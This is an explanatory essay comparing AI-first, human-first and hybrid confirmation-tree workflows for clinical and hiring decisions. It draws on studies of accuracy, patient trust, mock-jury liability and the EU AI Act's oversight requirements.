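The researchers assembled the confirmation tree's decisions from answers people had given for other purposes, so nobody in these datasets worked in one. In a real confirmation tree, the first doctor might take less care because she knows a colleague will settle any disagreement. The second doctor would know the case was disputed, which might make her more careful than the people in the data. A trial would have to measure both effects.

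The workflows also required different amounts of work. In the example, the tree needs 138 readings for every 100 X-rays, while a human-first workflow needs 100 readings and a second look at 38 of them. A hospital with enough staff for the extra readings could instead assign them to a second doctor who sees the AI's advice, but Berger and colleagues did not test this. For the rearrest data, they used only the participants who had judged before seeing the AI's prediction. People who see advice first often follow it more, so the tree's lead over an AI-first workflow could be smaller when the AI is good.

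All the datasets involved choices between two answers. With more than two possible answers, there may be no majority. If the first doctor says bronchitis, the AI says pneumonia and the second doctor says heart failure, the hospital would have to accept the second doctor's answer or ask a third doctor.

The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences held for other tools, the tree would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. But an AI that is right 77% of the time overall, as in these datasets, may be wrong about most patients with a rare disease or an unusual scan. For those patients, a doctor who records her own judgement before seeing the advice would be more likely than the tree to reach the right answer.

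## Choosing a workflow for accuracy, time, responsibility and patient trust

A hospital with only one doctor available for each X-ray can't use the hybrid confirmation tree, because it has nobody to settle disagreements. It has to choose between AI-first and human-first. The order affects accuracy, and it can also change how long a reading takes, how much patients trust the result and whether a jury blames the doctor for a mistake.

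### A rule for choosing the order

The order matters mainly in cases where the doctor and the tool would give different answers if each judged alone. Let *a* be the share of cases where only the tool is right and *b* the share where only the doctor is right. Suppose that in these cases, switching from human-first to AI-first raises the doctor's adoption of correct advice by *x* and her adoption of wrong advice by *y*. Her accuracy then changes by

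*a* × *x* − *b* × *y*.

AI-first is more accurate when the result is positive. In the earlier example of a doctor who is right 70% of the time and a tool that is right 80% of the time, *a* is 24% and *b* is 14%. If AI-first raises both adoption rates by ten points, she gains 2.4 points of accuracy and loses 1.4, for a net gain of one point. Human-first would be more accurate only if AI-first raised her adoption of wrong advice more than 1.7 times (24/14) as much as her adoption of correct advice.

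The difference between *a* and *b* equals the difference in accuracy between the tool and the doctor, because the cases that both get right cancel out. So if the two adoption rates rise equally, AI-first is better whenever the tool is more accurate than the doctor.

Showing the AI's suggestion immediately can raise the adoption of wrong advice more than that of correct advice. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on replacing ingredients in meals, the AI would have been right and the person wrong on about 45% of meals, and the reverse on about 12%. By a rough calculation from the published averages, showing the suggestion immediately raised the adoption of correct advice by about 8 percentage points and of wrong advice by about 39, compared with the forcing functions. The larger rise for wrong advice was enough to offset the AI's higher accuracy.

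A hospital can estimate *a* and *b* by having doctors read a set of old X-rays without the tool, then comparing the doctors' answers and the tool's with the confirmed diagnoses. To estimate *x* and *y*, it has to randomise the order.

### When some errors do more harm than others

The rule counts every error equally, but missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. Suppose the disagreements in the example divide as follows (the figures are invented).

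| Cases per 100 patients | Only the tool is right | Only the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has pneumonia | 4 | 8 |
| Patient does not have pneumonia | 20 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 14 |

If AI-first again raises both adoption rates by ten points, it prevents 0.4 missed cases per 100 patients but causes 0.8, and it prevents 2 unnecessary treatments but causes 0.6. The net effect is 0.4 more missed cases and 1.4 fewer unnecessary treatments, which makes one more correct decision per 100 patients. AI-first still does more harm than good if a missed case is more than 3.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. With a tool that mostly catches cases doctors miss, giving missed cases more weight would strengthen the argument for AI-first.

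Time belongs in the same calculation if human-first makes each reading longer, as the uncertain estimates for lung nodules suggest it might.

### Comparing the workflow with both alternatives

Even with the better order, having the doctor and the tool work together may not be the right choice. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that an organisation should keep a joint workflow only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. They reanalysed one study of melanoma diagnosis and one dataset of chest X-rays, in which clinicians had judged the same cases with and without AI. The table shows differences in the average of the 0-to-1 score that Green and Chen used for their forecasts.

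| Clinicians with AI | Compared with clinicians alone | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, AI support | +0.084 | −0.021 |
| Melanoma, AI support with explanations | +0.071 | −0.033 |
| Chest X-rays, four versions of the task | +0.002 to +0.019 | −0.014 to −0.025 |

Clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone in all six comparisons. The gaps between assisted clinicians and the AI are only about two to three times their standard errors, although Khosravi and Huo describe them as far larger than those errors. The consistent direction of the results is more persuasive than any single comparison.

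A hospital that compared assisted clinicians only with unassisted ones would conclude that the melanoma tool worked well, but would miss that the clinicians could have scored higher by copying the tool's probabilities. On cases like these, a workflow that made clinicians discount the tool further would probably lower their scores. The tool's higher score isn't enough reason to remove the clinician, because it counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, and the clinicians were not treating patients. People and AI can also do better together than either does alone. On a coding benchmark that Khosravi and Huo cite, the AI alone solved 0.7% of tasks, people alone 19% and the two together 31%.

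The human-first order makes these comparisons easier because the hospital records both the doctor's own answer and the tool's. Her answer is only an approximate baseline, since she may take less care when she knows that advice is coming. With the AI-first order, the hospital has to pay for some extra readings without AI. Khosravi and Huo propose choosing these cases at random, with a higher probability where the missing answer is hard to predict and a lower one where it is expensive to obtain. If a scan had a one in five chance of selection, its result counts five times to correct for the scans left out. Their method also puts more of the budget into whichever comparison is harder to settle. In simulations, this helped when one comparison was much harder than the other, but a standard method did better when they were about equally hard.

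### What patients trust

Patients may care about the order even if it doesn't affect accuracy. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. Participants imagined being the patient in four eye consultations, including a screening appointment and an emergency, and rated their trust in the doctor's decisions on a seven-point scale.

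In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust was 5.28 when the doctor used no AI and 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features of the image. It fell to 5.00 when the AI also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied the order.

| | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlights features, AI-first | 5.51 | 5.89 |
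| AI highlights features, human-first | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, AI-first | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, human-first | 5.35 | 5.67 |

When the AI suggested a diagnosis, trust was about half a point higher if the doctor had judged first (p < 0.001). When the AI only highlighted features, the order made almost no difference. The effect on willingness to follow the advice was smaller, and the difference between 5.38 and 5.67 was not significant. Every imagined consultation ended with a worrying result, so most participants may have wanted treatment regardless of how the doctor had reached her decision.

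In the human-first versions, the doctor also told the patient her own assessment before looking at the AI's. Some of the extra trust may therefore come from hearing her opinion. If so, a doctor who records an initial judgement without saying it aloud would gain less trust than the experiment suggests. The participants' average age was 25, and most were students with jobs, so older patients with eye disease may react differently. The pattern did not differ detectably between the four consultations.

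Participants' comments suggest that they preferred human-first because they thought it would protect the doctor from the AI's mistakes. The accuracy experiments only partly support this belief, since human-first can also lead doctors to reject correct advice. A hospital can reasonably use human-first to reassure patients, but their trust is not evidence that the diagnosis is better.

### How jurors judge a missed finding

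Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the two cases had 652 and 682 participants. These are the results for the brain bleed.

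| What jurors read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly for missing the same bleed when the AI had found it. This is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who ignores a correct warning has had more chance to avoid the mistake. But a radiologist who rightly ignores many false warnings will eventually ignore a correct one, and a jury sees only that case. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more lenient.

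The same research group then tested whether it matters if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result, again with a brain bleed that she missed and the AI found. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When she had read it first without AI and then again with it, 52.9% did (282 participants, p = 0.0002). This is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which suggests that reading first without AI removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with it.

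The human-first radiologist had also read the scan twice, which may have made her seem more careful. Comparing her with a radiologist who read it twice after seeing the AI's result would separate the effect of order from the effect of effort. Unlike a real jury, participants did not hear from lawyers or expert witnesses.

Neither experiment tested a case in which a radiologist was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. A human-first workflow would leave a record of that switch, and jurors might judge it harshly. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer could see that the radiologist had disagreed with the AI.

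### Treatment advice in the United States and Germany

German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions may matter more there than the public's. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues therefore surveyed 248 German physicians as well as 1,202 laypeople in the United States and 1,358 in Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The US part repeated an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) and confirmed its results.

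Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the AI's influence more clearly. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how much higher doctors were rated when the AI had recommended the dose they gave.

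| Dose the doctor gave | US laypeople | German laypeople | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.42 | +0.30 | +0.24 |
| Nonstandard | +0.42 | +0.07 | About +0.75 |

The AI's support helped the doctor in every comparison, though two of the effects (0.07 and 0.24) were not significant. If the AI recommends a nonstandard dose, the doctor can have the support of the AI or of standard care, but not both. This explains why Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting and rejecting such advice looked about equally reasonable. If the AI recommends standard care, a doctor worried about lawsuits has two reasons to accept the advice.

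### Why agreement can be the safer choice

A doctor who follows wrong advice may share the blame with the tool's manufacturer, while a doctor who rejects correct advice is likely to bear it alone. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, model the incentive this creates. Let *L* be the doctor's cost if she wrongly rejects the advice, *S* her cost if she wrongly follows it, and *p* the probability that it is right. Following the advice has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *S* and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Following is the safer choice for her when

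*p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*).

If a doctor bears the full cost of a mistake whether she followed or overrode the advice, she should follow it when it is more likely right than wrong. But if following wrong advice costs her only a quarter as much as overriding right advice, the threshold falls to 20%. She would then protect herself by following a tool that she thinks has only a 30% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues call this a form of defensive medicine, making medical decisions to avoid lawsuits instead of to help the patient. It may also be one source of the extra cost of overriding the AI in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

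Wei and colleagues use the tool's general accuracy for *p*, but a doctor who has examined the patient should use her own estimate for that patient, which may be much lower. They also chose the costs for illustration. The mock-jury results suggest that agreeing with the AI only partly protects a doctor from blame, since half the jurors still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed.

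Wei and colleagues argue that good explanations would reduce a doctor's incentive to agree with the AI, because if she could have checked its reasoning, she would be fully responsible for following it. This assumes that she can recognise a bad explanation.

The pressure is strongest when the AI reports a dangerous finding. A radiologist who follows a false alarm may send the patient for another scan, but one who dismisses a real bleed may be sued. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a researcher on the mock-jury experiments, says that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

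A human-first workflow should weaken this pressure without removing it. Suppose a radiologist still thinks there is a 10% chance of a bleed after seeing the AI's flag, and every missed bleed leads to a trial. Based on the mock-jury figures, her chance of losing a case if she dismisses the flag is about 7.5% in an AI-first workflow and 5.3% in a human-first one. The lower risk makes it easier for her to dismiss the flag, whether it is a false alarm or a correct warning.

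### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act does not prescribe an order for human judgment and AI advice. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse the output, and "remain aware" of their own possible automation bias.

Both orders therefore seem compatible with the article, as long as the doctor can override the tool. An AI diagnosis already in the record is probably acceptable too, but it would be hard to reconcile with the requirement if she couldn't easily delete it. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It doesn't require them to judge before seeing the system's answer.

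These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their starting date as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives recruitment as an example of the first group and medical devices of the second. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

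A hospital should also check whether the developer tested the tool as a second or a concurrent reader. If the hospital uses it in the other mode, the published results may not apply.

### An emergency scan

None of the studies compared these workflows in a real emergency department, screening programme or hiring process, so the recommendations for these settings are inferences.

Suppose a patient arrives with stroke symptoms, and the doctor must rule out a brain bleed before giving a clot-dissolving drug. Both delay and a missed bleed can cause lasting damage. An AI-first workflow is better if the tool finds bleeds more accurately than the doctors on duty and making their own judgement first would delay treatment. The doctor should still examine the whole scan, and the form should start blank so that it doesn't default to "no bleed" when the AI flags nothing.

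The evidence on trust and liability favours human-first, even in an emergency. Human-first would add almost no time if the doctor could record a quick "bleed" or "no bleed" while the software is still processing the scan. The hospital could then choose it unless its own tests showed that doctors rejected too many correct warnings. In either order, the doctor should look again immediately if an alert contradicts her judgment.

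### A screening programme

Screening is less urgent, and the programme can plan its staffing in advance, so it could use the hybrid confirmation tree, with a second radiologist to settle disagreements. Because the radiologist and the AI answer independently, the programme could also track how well each performs.

Disagreements should be less common than in the datasets Berger and colleagues used, because most people screened are healthy. Suppose the tool flags 54 of 1,000 people, as in the earlier example, and the radiologist flags 40. They can disagree on at most 94 of the 1,000 scans, so the second radiologist would read fewer than one in ten.

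The programme should not judge this workflow by overall accuracy, because calling everyone healthy would be right 99.5% of the time. In Berger and colleagues' data, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right. If that rate held in screening, the second radiologist would dismiss nearly three in ten of the cancers that only the AI had found. The programme might therefore order another test whenever the AI flags cancer with very high confidence, even if both radiologists disagree.

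### A hiring decision

An employer usually can't calculate *a* and *b*, because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. It therefore can't easily tell whether the tool is more accurate than its recruiters. A tool trained on past hiring decisions may also repeat the mistakes in them.

Hiring is rarely an emergency, so the employer can use a human-first workflow. Each recruiter would score an application against written criteria before seeing the tool's score, and give a reason for any later change. The employer should hide the tool's ranking until the recruiter has scored the application, because participants in the recruitment experiment by Malin and colleagues paid little attention to applicants ranked near the bottom.

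Recruiters with thousands of applications may not have time to score them all before seeing an AI tool's rankings. The employer could let the tool decide which applications they read first, but also have them score a random sample without seeing its rankings, including applicants it ranked low. The sample would show how often the tool ranks people low whom recruiters would have interviewed. To find out whether the recruiters or the tool were right about these applicants, the employer would have to hire some of them and see how they perform.
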